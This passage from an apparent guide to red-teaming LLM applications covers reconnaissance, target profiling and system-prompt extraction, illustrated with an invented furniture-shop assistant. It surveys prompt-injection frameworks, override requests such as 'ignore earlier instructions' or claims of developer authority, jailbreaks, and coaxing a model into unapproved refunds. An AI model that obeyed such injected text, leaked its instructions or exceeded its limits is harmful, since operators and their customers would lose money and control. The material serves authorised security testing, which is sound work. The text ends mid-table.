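# Black-box reconnaissance of AI applications before attack generation

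## What a tester needs to know about an AI application

Many companies build products such as support assistants, coding tools and internal document search on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. In red teaming, security testers attack these products, with permission, to find out what a hostile user could make them do. To tailor an attack to a product, testers need to know the developer's instructions to the model, the actions the model can trigger, and the rules it should follow, but they often start without this information. Black-box reconnaissance means inferring it from public material and the product's replies before writing any attacks.

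Testers need reconnaissance because stock attacks don't work on every application. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried such attacks on ten commercial applications. The attacks partly succeeded on two and failed on the other eight.

### Oakline, an invented example

Oakline is the support assistant of an imaginary furniture shop. Its model has three tools, which search the shop's help articles, look up orders, and issue refunds. The developer has instructed the model to refund up to $50 without asking a human, and never to name a competitor. A filter blocks incoming messages that contain a card number. The refund tool sends its requests to a separate service, which accepts any amount up to $100. The developer does not know this and assumes that the limit is $50.

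The reader has all of these facts. The tester has none of them, only the chat window and whatever the shop publishes about itself.

### One message, from the customer's keyboard to the reply

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked shade, gives the order number, and asks for the $38 back.

The message first reaches a guardrail, a filter or classifier outside the main model that can block or alter what goes in or comes out. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for its NeMo Guardrails software, lists five places to put one: on the user's input, on retrieved documents, on the course of the conversation, on tool calls, and on the output. Input and output guardrails are the most common. An input guardrail can also rewrite the message, for instance by masking personal data, so that the model answers a text the customer never wrote. Oakline's only guardrail checks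 for card numbers, finds none here, and lets the message through. If the customer had pasted in a card number, the guardrail would have blocked the message before it reached the model, and the refusal on the screen would have come from the guardrail.

Next the application assembles the model's input. In the basic design that Liu and colleagues describe, the developer writes a prompt with a gap in it, the software inserts the user's words into the gap, and the model receives the combined text. Developers now usually keep their instructions separate in a system prompt, which the model receives with each conversation and the user normally does not see. Oakline's system prompt contains the $50 rule and the ban on naming competitors.

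Each tool that an AI application can call has a definition, which gives the tool's name, when to use it, and the arguments it takes. According to OpenAI's *function calling* guide, OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message alongside the developer's rules, so a tester who recovers that message may also learn about the tools. But developers with many tools can hold some definitions back until the model searches for them, and even a perfect copy of the opening text would not include those.

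Many applications also search a store of texts at this stage for passages related to the question and paste the best matches into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Oakline retrieves articles through the help-article tool, so they enter the conversation only when the model requests a search.

To use a tool, the model produces a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The application's code, not the model, executes the request and sends back the result, and the model then writes a reply or requests another tool. For the lamp, the model first requests the order lookup and gets back the item and its price. It may search the help articles for the policy on damaged goods. Then it requests a refund of $38, and the application forwards this to the refund service, which pays it.

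If the customer asks for $80 instead, the model is supposed to leave the refund to a human. But this limit is only an instruction in the system prompt, so a clever enough message might get the model to request the refund anyway, and the service would then pay it. The service would reject a request for $120, whatever the customer had talked the model into. Oakline therefore has two refund limits, one much weaker than the other, and a customer who only asks for $38 won't reach either.

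How much a conversation can change what a tool does also depends on how the developer wrote the tool. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. In its example, a customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the code should supply the order number and the refund tool should take no arguments. No message in the chat could then redirect the refund to a different order.

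In the last step, the application handles the model's answer. Some products pass it through an output guardrail, which can edit or block it, and some convert it into another format or use it to trigger a further action. Oakline just displays it. The customer reads a sentence or two confirming the refund, and a tester in the customer's position would have only those sentences and the original message to work from.

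### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, gives definitions that suit deployed products:

- Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and anything else that shows from outside.
- Grey-box access covers the deployment: the system prompt in force, the document store, the logs, the record of tool calls, and the configuration that connects the parts. It does not include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.
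- White-box access covers the model's internals and their history, including weights, training data and the training pipeline.

A grey-box tester of Oakline would read the $50 rule in the prompt, which the shop's software sends with each conversation. The model's weights would not contain the rule, so a company could hold all of them and know nothing about the shop's refunds. A higher level of access therefore does not always include the information available at the level below.

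"Grey-box" also has a second meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) deals with models rather than the products around them, and uses the term for limited access to model internals, such as neuron activations or log-probabilities (the model's numerical scores for possible next words). That access would be little help with Oakline. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) applies the term to applications, and describes a grey-box stage in which the LLM itself stays a black box. Its reason is that retrieval, memory, prompts, tools and validators all change the responses, and so change the risks of the deployed system.

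Many testers have only black-box access. A hospital considering a vendor's assistant can try the product, but the vendor may treat the system prompt as a trade secret. A researcher studying someone else's public chatbot has the same access as any customer. Some clients choose to limit testers to black-box access because they want to know what a stranger could do without starting from the prompt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies becoming more secretive about their data, model designs and other components as competition increases. Both works are mostly about AI developers and their models, so they are only indirect evidence about small products such as a shop's AI assistant, but vendors of those products are probably not much more open.

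*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that black-box results depend heavily on the evaluator's techniques, because nobody can sample more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. For example, a tester who never mentions a broken lamp may never find out that Oakline can pay refunds.

Still, working from outside has an advantage. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* notes that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests. This could matter for Oakline's $100 ceiling. A tester who reads the prompt will write down "$50" and might well stop there, but getting the live system to pay $80 would reveal something the developer could not have told them.

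### The target profile

The application under test is the target, and the tester's written record of it is the target profile. It has four parts.

| Part | What it records | True entry for Oakline |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The job the application does, and the form of its inputs and outputs | Answers customers' questions about a furniture shop and their orders, by text chat |
| Limits | What it should refuse, and which component does the refusing | Model: no refund above $50 without human approval, no competitor names. Input guardrail: no card numbers. Refund service: nothing above $100 |
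| Tools | What it can look up or change | Search help articles, look up an order, issue a refund |
| Users | Who uses it, and what each kind of user may do | Customers of the shop, plus staff who approve larger refunds |

A tester needs to know what each user is entitled to, which people tend to forget. The same action can be fine for one person and a breach for another. For example, an assistant is doing its job when it reads out an order to the customer who placed it, but reading that order to somebody else is a leak.

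Some entries come from the developer (supplied context). The tester has to work out the rest (inferred context), either by hand or with a discovery agent, a program that questions the target automatically. Supplied context is usually the better starting point, but it is limited to what the developer knows, and Oakline's developer would leave out the $100. Any profile also goes out of date. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* lists model updates, new information sources, and changes to configuration or rules among the things that can alter a system's behaviour, so a profile should at least be dated.

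The profile has two uses in a red-teaming system, one in the attack generator and one in the evaluator. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most automated systems share. The generator writes an attack and sends it to the target, the evaluator judges the exchange, and the generator uses the verdict to adapt its next attempt. The evaluator, or grader, may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, or a second LLM with instructions for judging.

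The attack generator needs the application's profile to write attacks specific to that application. If it knows nothing about Oakline, it can only write generic requests for dangerous or offensive material, which do little to test how the shop handles refunds. Once it has the tool list, it can write a sad story about a damaged sofa and ask for a $90 refund.

The grader needs the profile just as much. A polite message granting a $90 refund looks like good customer service to a grader that doesn't have the $50 rule. A simple word list would catch every violation of the ban on naming competitors, but writing it requires knowing that the ban exists and which shops count as competitors.

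Since the generator and grader both work from the profile, a mistake in it can pass unnoticed. Suppose the tester records Oakline's limit as $100. The generator then writes attacks that seek refunds above $100, all of which the refund service rejects, and if an $80 refund does go through, the grader marks it as permitted. The test ends with a clean result even though the weakness is still there. If the recorded limit were too low, say $25, the test would produce many false alarms about refunds that the shop allows.

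### Where reconnaissance stops and attack begins

A probe is an input that a tester sends to learn about the target, while an attack is one meant to make the target break a rule. For example, asking Oakline what it does about damaged goods is a probe, and talking it into an $80 refund for an undamaged chair is an attack.

The standard vocabulary comes from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems, in which each broad goal is a "tactic". Its Reconnaissance tactic covers gathering information, actively or passively, to plan later operations. A separate tactic, Discovery, covers learning about a system and its surroundings, often from a foothold inside. That division suits a corporate network, where getting in is the hard part, but the two tactics overlap for a public chatbot that anyone can use. MITRE puts identifying the document sources behind a RAG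 system under Reconnaissance and finding out an agent's tools under Discovery, but both are reconnaissance in the ordinary sense, and a tester might do both in one conversation with Oakline.

Asking for the system prompt is harder to classify because the same message could fall under two MITRE entries. "System Prompt" (AML.T0069.002) belongs to Discovery, because the instructions show what the system can do and help an attacker get around its guardrails. "Extract LLM System Prompt" (AML.T0056) belongs to Exfiltration, the tactic for stealing information, because a prompt can be valuable intellectual property.

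In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the security foundation OWASP tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. It adds that attackers can almost certainly work out many of the prompt's restrictions just by using the application. OWASP sees the real risk in the application's underlying weaknesses rather than in the leak itself. One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get past it, but this is true only if nothing outside the model, such as the bank's own systems, enforces it.

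By that standard, a leak of Oakline's prompt would be mildly embarrassing, and the serious problem is that between $50 and $100 the shop's money is protected only if the model follows its instructions. This seems right for Oakline. It would be wrong for a product whose prompt contains a password, or for a company that sells the prompt as its product, where getting the text is already a successful attack. A tester who asks for the prompt should agree with the client beforehand on whether disclosure counts as a finding and, if it does, record any disclosure in the profile and the results.

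Probes can also do unintended damage. If a tester requests a $60 refund as a probe, only to see whether Oakline declines, and it doesn't, the refund service pays out $60 of real money. When a target has tools that change things, the tester needs test orders or an agreed cap on losses before asking the first question about refunds.

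## Working out purpose and format from documents and ordinary use

A tester can learn most of what an application is for, and what its inputs and outputs look like, without sending anything unusual. Public documents describe its purpose, and a few ordinary questions show how it handles what users type. Even ordinary questions cost money and can affect real accounts, so the tester does some preparation before asking them.

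### Preparation

The tester and the client first agree on a scope, as in the conventional security testing that *Penetration Testing for System Security* (2025) describes. For high-risk AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends writing down whether the imagined attacker is an insider or an outsider, which tools the tests may reach, how much social engineering the client allows, and what counts as success. Social engineering is easy to forget with a chatbot, but staff approve Oakline's larger refunds, so a test message could deceive one of them.

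Besides test orders, the tester needs customer accounts that exist only for the test, preferably two, because some later questions are about whether one customer can see another's data.

Each question should normally go into a fresh session, because the model also receives the earlier messages in a conversation and its reply may depend on them. Asking a question more than once also helps, because the same model can answer it differently. Repeating the exact wording can backfire, however. *LoopTrap* (2026), an attack framework for AI agents, varies its questions in case the agent returns a stored answer to a repeated one.

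A query budget limits how many messages the tester may send. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source testing tool from the Chinese company Tencent. They note that every exchange with a hosted agent costs money and counts against the host's rate limits, and their tool reports the total number of exchanges as a cost of the test. A budget also allows a fair comparison between two testers, since one who sends ten times as many messages will probably find more.

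Finally, the tester logs every exchange word for word, with the time, account and session. In AI-Infra-Guard, each finding comes with the exact exchange that established it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends recording tool calls and memory use, and repeating the tests whenever the product changes. A black-box tester of Oakline can't see the tool calls, but can at least record how long each reply took.

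### What the tester can read before sending a message

Documentation and advertising usually reveal an application's purpose and roughly what it can do. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who cannot see the system prompt or any tool call and doesn't know the tool's exact name or arguments, but who has learned roughly what the tool does from public descriptions, advertised capabilities and typical uses. In *Daydreaming* (2026), a study of copying a vendor's hidden agent instructions, the attacker is a paying customer with a fixed number of queries who starts with a public description of the skill and the format it accepts tasks in. Both papers assume this knowledge and don't measure how much vendors publish, but a tester can check that for one product in an afternoon.

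An upload button in the interface suggests that the application accepts files, and a character limit shows how long an attack can be. Suggested questions are especially useful because the developer presumably chose ones that work.

Other websites may show where else the application runs. Many agent platforms let customers embed an agent in a web page through an iframe, which displays one page inside another. Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* explains that this leaves links between the agent and the sites that embed it. A tester who follows them might discover that a shop's customer assistant also runs on a staff portal, where users have different rights. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* adds that a program can often find publicly accessible agents across several platforms. An agent found this way may belong to someone else, so the tester should ask the client before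 sending it anything.

Sometimes the system prompt itself is public, because the developer released it or someone extracted it earlier. Liu and colleagues printed the prompt they had extracted from the writing assistant Writesonic, with the company's permission. It included an instruction to favour the company's products in any comparison and a stock reply for questions the model couldn't answer. Because the prompt dates from 2023, it is better evidence of what the company cared about then than of its current rules.

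The tester should record all of this in the target profile, with its source and date. Advertising may describe a feature that the developer has since removed, and documentation can lag behind the product. The tester can use public material to decide what to look for, then check whether it is there through ordinary use.

### Why stock attacks failed on ten commercial applications

Liu and colleagues made reading the documents and using the application normally a named stage, "context inference", in an early attack framework called HouYi. They designed the framework after stock attacks did badly in the pilot.

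For the pilot, the researchers chose two applications from each of five categories: chatbots, writing assistants, code assistants, business analysis and creative generation. They tried three kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text meant to replace the developer's instructions. The first kind adds a command to the user's input. The second uses special characters, such as line breaks, to separate the command from the text before it. The third tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Each attack included one of three test requests: print a set phrase, name the capital of the United States, or repeat the prompt. The researchers tried each attack five times.

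Even the two partial successes the researchers reported were doubtful. Their detailed results list successes on three applications, and they discount all three. Two were chatbots that printed the phrase and named the capital, but answering users is a chatbot's purpose. The third, a code assistant for building web pages, produced the phrase in four of five attempts, inside a snippet of page code, which is close to its normal job. The researchers therefore had to know what each application was for to decide whether an attack had worked.

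DecisionAI, the researchers' pseudonym for one of the business tools, is an example of how the failures happened. A user enters a decision, such as whether to do a PhD, and the application rephrases it and analyses its advantages and disadvantages. When the researchers entered an attack as the decision, the rephrasing step removed the special characters and the application analysed what was left. One of the more complicated attacks made the application stall and return a server error, which used up a paid credit.

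Liu and colleagues found three reasons for the failures:

- Some applications treat the user's text as data. DecisionAI's model receives it as material to analyse, so it is less likely to obey a command inside it. Several applications responded to an order to ignore their instructions by writing something about the word "ignore".
- Some applications require a particular format. In manual trials, an attack on the code assistant looked likely to succeed once the researchers specified the format of the answer. The model had probably been vulnerable all along, but the web page could not display the result.
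- Some applications work in several steps with a time limit on each. A tutoring application, for example, may take a question, clarify it and then solve it. If an injected request makes the model write for too long, the application gives up before the user sees anything.

A tester could have noticed most of this by using these products normally for a few minutes. DecisionAI rephrases every input on the screen, and any user can see that a page displays only code.

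### Context inference, step by step

HouYi therefore begins by using the application as its documentation recommends. The stage works as follows:

1. HouYi goes through the documentation and usage examples and extracts a variety of example questions.
2. It sends these questions to the application and records the answers.
3. It assembles the questions and answers into a single document.
4. An LLM reads the document and judges three things: the application's core purpose, the kind of question it receives, and whether the inputs and outputs follow a particular format.
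5. HouYi saves the three judgements in ordinary language for the later stages.

For DecisionAI, good judgements would be that the application helps people weigh up decisions, analyses the user's text instead of answering it, and returns a list of advantages and disadvantages. These judgements cover the purpose part of a target profile fairly well, but the stage leaves out limits, tools and kinds of user.

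The stage was also partly manual, because the researchers extracted each application's documentation and programming interface by hand so that HouYi could connect to it. A tester who has only a chat window can do the whole stage manually by copying the application's answers into a document and asking any capable LLM the three questions.

### How the inferred context shapes an attack

The idea for HouYi's attacks came from SQL injection, in which the attacker's text closes the database command in progress so that the database runs the rest of the text as a new command. Closing off a conversation with an LLM is harder because the conversation has no fixed grammar, and the attacker needs some idea of what the model was doing.

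HouYi builds its message from three parts, one of which, the framework component, looks like a normal request. An LLM writes this request from example questions that worked during context inference. The request should produce an answer that varies little each time and is short, which reduces the risk of hitting a time limit.

The separator component comes next and is meant to make the model treat the rest of the message as a new instruction. HouYi has an LLM write the separator from the inferred context, so it can refer to the task the application has just done, whereas a stock attack can only refer to earlier instructions in general.

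The disruptor component contains what the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues found that it works better when it asks for a short answer in the application's usual format.

HouYi sends the combined message, has an LLM assess the response, and changes the message if the attack failed. The first attempt is deliberately simple, with no framework or separator and an easy question whose answer the researchers know. HouYi uses the example inputs and writes a separator only if this attempt fails. An attack on a weak application may therefore succeed before HouYi has used any of the context it collected.

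### What HouYi's results leave open

Liu and colleagues ran HouYi against 36 applications, the ten from the pilot and 26 others, and found 31 vulnerable. Ten vendors confirmed the findings. One was Notion, whose note-taking product had over 20 million users. The researchers pursued five goals: leaking the prompt, generating code, adding text to the output, writing spam, and getting personal information from users. They tried each attack five times and checked the results by hand.

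Seven of the pilot applications had resisted every stock attack, and HouYi broke five of them, including DecisionAI. This is the closest the study comes to showing that context inference helps. But HouYi also had better separators, adjusted its messages after each failure, and pursued different goals, so the improvement could have come from any of these.

An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes, could have separated these causes. Liu and colleagues ran one only on the separators, comparing the full system with three versions that relied on special characters alone, on switching language alone, or on the meaning of the task alone. The full system found the most vulnerable applications, and the version with only special characters found the fewest. The version that used the meaning of the task did best of the three, which is mildly encouraging, since an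 attacker needs to know the task to write that kind of separator. But every version used context inference, so its contribution remains unknown.

The study also does not measure how accurate the inferred context was, and none of its research questions covers this. Liu and colleagues call the inferred context a "valuable approximation" that may not match the real one. They also chose applications with clear documentation and usage examples. An internal company tool with neither would give HouYi much less information to start from.

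The count of 31 also depends on what each application was supposed to do. The two chatbots whose answers the researchers discounted in the pilot appear in the main results as vulnerable, partly because they would write a sorting program on request, which may be normal for a chatbot. Liu and colleagues have a reason to count this, since the developer pays for the computing. They estimated that an attacker could cost the developers of Parea, a free tool for improving prompts, $259.20 a day. Still, answering such requests is a breach only if the developer did not mean to offer that help, and a tester cannot always tell from outside.

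HouYi failed against five applications. Liu and colleagues attributed this to specialised models in three cases, heavy processing of the model's output in another, and a combination of an LLM with a speech model in the last. Knowing the output format is not much use if the application rewrites what the model produces. All these results are from 2023, and the researchers expected some of the weaknesses to disappear as vendors changed models and added protection.

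### What later frameworks kept and changed

Later descriptions and versions of HouYi do not always include context inference. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, lists it as the first of the attack's three steps. *SoK* (2026), which classifies the ways of constructing an injection, treats it as a search method and leaves it out of the classification. The security company Mindgard's own version of HouYi uses the same three-part message but has no inference step. Its program uses a genetic algorithm to rank, merge and mutate candidate messages to find better ones. This can work without any explanation of the target, but it probably takes many more messages, which is a drawback on a metered service.

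*RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses profiling to choose the goal of the attack as well as its wording. The system greets the application, asks what it is, and continues the conversation until it has identified the application's scope and functions, such as whether it connects to external tools. An LLM then writes a malicious goal suited to that application. RedAgent looks for jailbreaks, in which a model produces harmful content that its safety training should have made it refuse. In the paper's example, a custom maths assistant refused a plain request for instructions on making a drug, but complied when the request looked like a maths task.

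Xu and colleagues tried this on 60 popular GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT that people publish on OpenAI's marketplace. They reported 60 severe vulnerabilities, at fewer than two queries each on average. The GPT-4 model on its own had taken 3.76 queries, so they concluded that applications with external data or tools are more vulnerable than the underlying models. This doesn't follow, because the models were tested on 50 fixed goals from public datasets, while each GPT was tested on a goal written for it. A scriptwriting assistant, for example, would probably write a violent script more readily. The query count also seems to leave out the profiling conversation, since counting starts from a goal that the system can write only after profiling.

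The experiments don't isolate the value of profiling either. In the tests on general models, the researchers replaced the profile-based goals with the fixed ones, and their ablation covered only the system's memory of past attacks. They also admit that RedAgent performs poorly on GPTs that require an upload or a specific kind of input. HouYi's question about format could help there. But asking an application what it does takes one message, while HouYi has to work through a set of examples. The risk of asking is confabulation, in which a model makes a plausible but false statement about its own instructions or abilities.

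Most frameworks from 2026 target agents, which are LLM applications that carry out tasks through a series of tool calls. Many cover indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the agent reads. For these attacks, the tester needs to know the agent's purpose, what it reads and what it can do afterwards.

In *Know Your Agent*, Eliav, Lenga and colleagues (2026) use only black-box access. They specify what knowledge reconnaissance should extract from an agent, and their program probes the agent, builds a target profile and uses it to write attacks.

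AI-Infra-Guard also profiles its target through conversation. It passes the resulting report to four workers, each of which handles one family of attacks. If the report shows that the target lacks the ability an attack needs, the worker sends at most one light probe and stops. This saves queries, but it makes a mistake in the profile more harmful. If the first conversation with Oakline missed the refund tool, the worker that tests tools might send a single message about it and move on.

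In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) reuse HouYi's idea of watching normal use. Their system gives a web-browsing agent an ordinary task, records what the agent does, and ranks the parts of each page by how prominent and exploitable they are. To do this, it reads the traffic between the agent and its LLM. Syros and colleagues call their attacker black-box because the agent runs on the attacker's own machine during this phase and the attacker needs no access to its code. But the traffic normally includes the system prompt, so the attacker's access is closer to grey-box. A customer of Oakline could not get this access.

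*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) starts from supplied context: the agent's specification, its tools and the places it reads from. It builds a graph of the routes by which outside text could lead to a harmful action, and marks each link with the test results so far. In the paper's example, text in a calendar entry reached the agent in all four tests and led it to send an email in two, while the route into the agent's memory was still untested. Testers could mark a profile built from inferred context in the same way, so that a guess from a help page would not look as reliable as something they had seen several times.

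*LoopTrap* uses "profiling" to mean measuring which kinds of manipulation work on an agent, rather than identifying its purpose. It runs the agent eight times, four normally and four with an injected instruction, so half of the runs are already attacks. The attacker uses the results to decide what to try first. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) places reconnaissance even later, after the model has started following an injected prompt, which then makes it report which files and tools it can access. Many such attacks skip that step because their designer has already tailored them to a known application.

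Some evidence suggests that ordinary conversation also reveals more than a reader would notice. White and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tested a method for recognising agents from their replies, including agents whose system prompts were new to the method. It achieved an AUC of 0.768 from a few turns of conversation and 0.943 from 50 conversations with each agent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of matches from non-matches. The method might help a tester notice that the application behind a familiar chat window has changed, but it doesn't describe the agents it recognises, so it wouldn't reveal that Oakline sells furniture.

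### Five ordinary questions for Oakline

Suppose the furniture shop has agreed to a test and created a customer account with an order for a $38 lamp. Its website advertises help with deliveries, orders and returns, and the chat window displays a suggested question about delivery times. The tester asks that question first and starts a new session for each question.

| What the tester asks | What comes back | What the tester can conclude | What stays open |
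|---|---|---|---|
| How long a sofa takes to arrive | Two to three weeks, in nearly the same words as a help article | It answers general questions about the shop | Whether it searched for the article or has the text in its system prompt |
| Where the lamp is, with the order number | The item, price and delivery date | It can obtain order data | Whether it checks who is asking |
| What happens if a lampshade arrives cracked | An offer to refund the lamp if the customer confirms the damage | Refunds are part of its job | Whether it pays them itself or passes them to staff |
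| For the steps of a return, as a table in Spanish | A table in Spanish | Its replies have no fixed language or layout | Whether a very long reply would also get through |
| Which wall colour suits a walnut table | General decorating advice | It answers questions beyond the shop's own business | How far from furniture it will go |

The tester should not accept the offer of a refund yet. Doing so could trigger a payment, and the question was only about purpose.

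The Spanish table suggests that Oakline doesn't have the format problem that defeated attacks on the code assistant, so an attacker can probably ask for plain-text answers later. The decorating advice shows the grader that Oakline gives general help in normal use, so a general answer during an attack isn't by itself a sign of success.

From these five exchanges, an LLM could answer HouYi's three questions correctly. Oakline is a support assistant for a furniture shop, customers ask it about deliveries, orders and returns, and it replies in free text. But none of the replies mentions the $50 rule, the ban on naming competitors or the filter for card numbers, because the tester asked nothing related to them. If the LLM also fills in the "Limits" part of the profile, it may well put "none", and the tester should change that to "unknown".

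## Recovering the hidden instructions

Oakline's limits are still marked "unknown" in the target profile, and two of them, the $50 rule and the ban on naming competitors, are in the system prompt. Prompt extraction means getting a target to disclose its system prompt, or reconstructing the prompt from the target's replies. Testers have three routes:

| Route | What the tester sends | When it suits | Main weakness |
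|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for disclosure | One or a few messages that request the instructions | At the start, on almost any target, because it costs so little | A filter or a well-trained model may refuse |
| Reconstruction from ordinary replies | Normal questions | When the target blocks requests for its instructions | Misses rules that no ordinary question touches |
| Adaptive search | A series of messages, each based on the last reply | When plain requests fail, or the prompt is long and has many parts | Takes the most messages and is easier to notice |

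### What to look for

A tester mostly needs the prompt's rules and tool names, because the attack generator and the grader work from those, while someone cloning the product may need the prompt word for word. For a tester, "Refunds above $50 need a person" is as useful as the developer's own sentence, and an exact copy of the paragraph about a friendly tone is no use. Exact wording matters when a rule could have a loophole. For instance, if Oakline's prompt sets the limit per request rather than per order, a customer could ask for $50 twice on the same order.

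The largest survey of leaked prompts suggests that testers will find an application's rules more often than details of its tools. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) obtained prompts from 1,064 of 1,200 public applications. Every prompt described the application's task and operating rules. Only 5.1% exposed workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools and with what arguments, and 1.6% contained secrets such as access keys. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a paid map service. A tester who finds such a key should report it at once rather than wait for the final write-up.

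### Asking outright

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, 2023) used simple text requests to recover hidden instructions from commercial products, including Claude and Bing Chat. They concluded that "prompts are not secrets".

A request can ask for the hidden instructions directly, or as a translation, a summary or a structured file. It can also claim to come from a developer or an auditor, or invite the model to complete a text that begins like a system prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2024 the Raccoon benchmark covered 14 categories of such requests.

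Requests of this kind still work on most small applications. Yang and colleagues chose 200 applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They collected queries from open-source security communities and sent each query to every application ten times. When they could reach the developer, they asked whether the recovered text was the real prompt. Otherwise, they required consistent text in at least seven of the ten replies, and two researchers had to agree that it was a leak. Depending on the platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications leaked their prompts.

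About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had instructions not to reveal them. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that such instructions offer little protection. It shows that the instructions often fail, but the researchers could not read the prompts of the applications that didn't leak. If nearly all of those prompts had the same instruction, it might be helping quite a lot.

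### Reconstructing the prompt from ordinary replies

The tester can also leave the instructions unmentioned and infer them from normal answers. A method from 2024 called output2prompt does this with a trained inversion model, which takes an application's replies and writes the prompt that probably produced them. *PromptKeeper* (2024), a paper on defences, describes how to build a model of this type:

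1. Collect many system prompts.
2. Give each one to an ordinary LLM, ask it questions, and save the replies.
3. Train a small model to predict the prompt from the replies. The one in *PromptKeeper* has 222 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.
4. Question the real target and feed its replies to the trained model.

According to *PTP* (2026), output2prompt needs about 64 replies per prompt and mostly recovers the meaning rather than the wording. *PTP* describes a newer inversion method that works from a single reply. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) uses several replies but assumes full access to the underlying model. A tester would have this access only if the target runs on a model that anyone can download and the tester knows which one.

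PRSA, from 2025, infers the hidden prompt from the style of the replies. It groups them by topic, picks out recurring features such as tone and structure, and combines these into a template for the prompt. This can go wrong when the question shapes the reply. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, asked a stock-control bot to introduce itself in detail, then tried PRSA on it. PRSA produced instructions for writing a four-part introduction to a bot but recovered none of the bot's actual tools or rules.

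None of these methods can reveal much about a rule that hasn't affected the replies. Sixty-four answers about sofas and lamps would give an inversion model plenty of evidence that Oakline works for a furniture shop, but if no customer had asked for more than $50, they would contain nothing about the limit. These methods are still worth trying if the tester already has a log of ordinary conversations, since they require no further messages.

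### From fixed queries to adaptive search

*PLEAK* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first automated attack built for prompt extraction. The attacker optimises the queries before contacting the target, using a "shadow" model, a stand-in that the attacker controls, and a collection of known system prompts. The attacker changes a query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to make the shadow model more likely to repeat its prompt. Searching for a query that reveals a whole prompt at once was too hard, so the search starts with the first few tokens of each prompt and gradually includes more. Finally, the attacker sends several finished queries to the real target and keeps the text that the replies have in common.

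PLeak recovered the exact prompt of 68% of 50 applications on Poe, compared with 20% for handwritten queries and 18% for queries adapted from jailbreaking methods. But it sent the same finished queries to every target, so it could not adjust them after a refusal.

Newer systems write each message after reading the last reply. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared one such system, JustAsk, with PLeak and Raccoon on four models given the same known prompt. Each method had three attempts, and its score measured how close in meaning its best result came to the real prompt, with 1 for a perfect match.

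| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

Raccoon's catalogue of handwritten requests did better than JustAsk on two models, about equally well on Claude Sonnet 4, and slightly worse on GPT-4o. Adaptive search now clearly outperforms PLeak, but a tester who can send only three messages would do well to take them from a good list.

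JustAsk averaged 0.703 and Raccoon 0.606 with 15 attempts on five commercial assistants. Two of the five, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, are open source, so their real prompts are available for comparison. JustAsk scored 0.872 on Gemini CLI and 0.671 on Codex CLI. When Zheng and colleagues added Raccoon's requests to JustAsk's strategies, the Gemini CLI score rose to 0.919 and the Codex CLI score stayed the same.

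### JustAsk: choosing what to try next

JustAsk is an AI agent with 28 extraction strategies. Fourteen use a single message, such as asking for the instructions in a particular format, claiming authority, or inviting the model to reflect on what guides it. The other fourteen use several messages, for instance starting with a small request and building up to a larger one. Zheng and colleagues wrote all 28 strategies, and the list doesn't change. The system, which they call "self-evolving", only learns which strategy to use on a given target.

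It chooses by an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, a standard method for deciding between an option that has worked and one that has barely had a trial. Before each attempt, JustAsk calculates a score for every strategy *s* and picks the highest:

UCB(*s*) = *r* + *c* × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

Here *r* is the strategy's success rate, *n* is the number of attempts with it, and *N* is the total number of attempts with all strategies. The constant *c*, which JustAsk sets to √2, controls the weight given to uncertainty. The second half of the formula is a bonus that shrinks each time JustAsk uses the strategy.

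Suppose JustAsk has tried eight times to extract Oakline's instructions. In four attempts, it asked for a summary of the instructions to use in documentation, and two of those succeeded. In another, it asked the model to reflect on its guidelines, but this failed. The other three attempts used different strategies.

| Strategy | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
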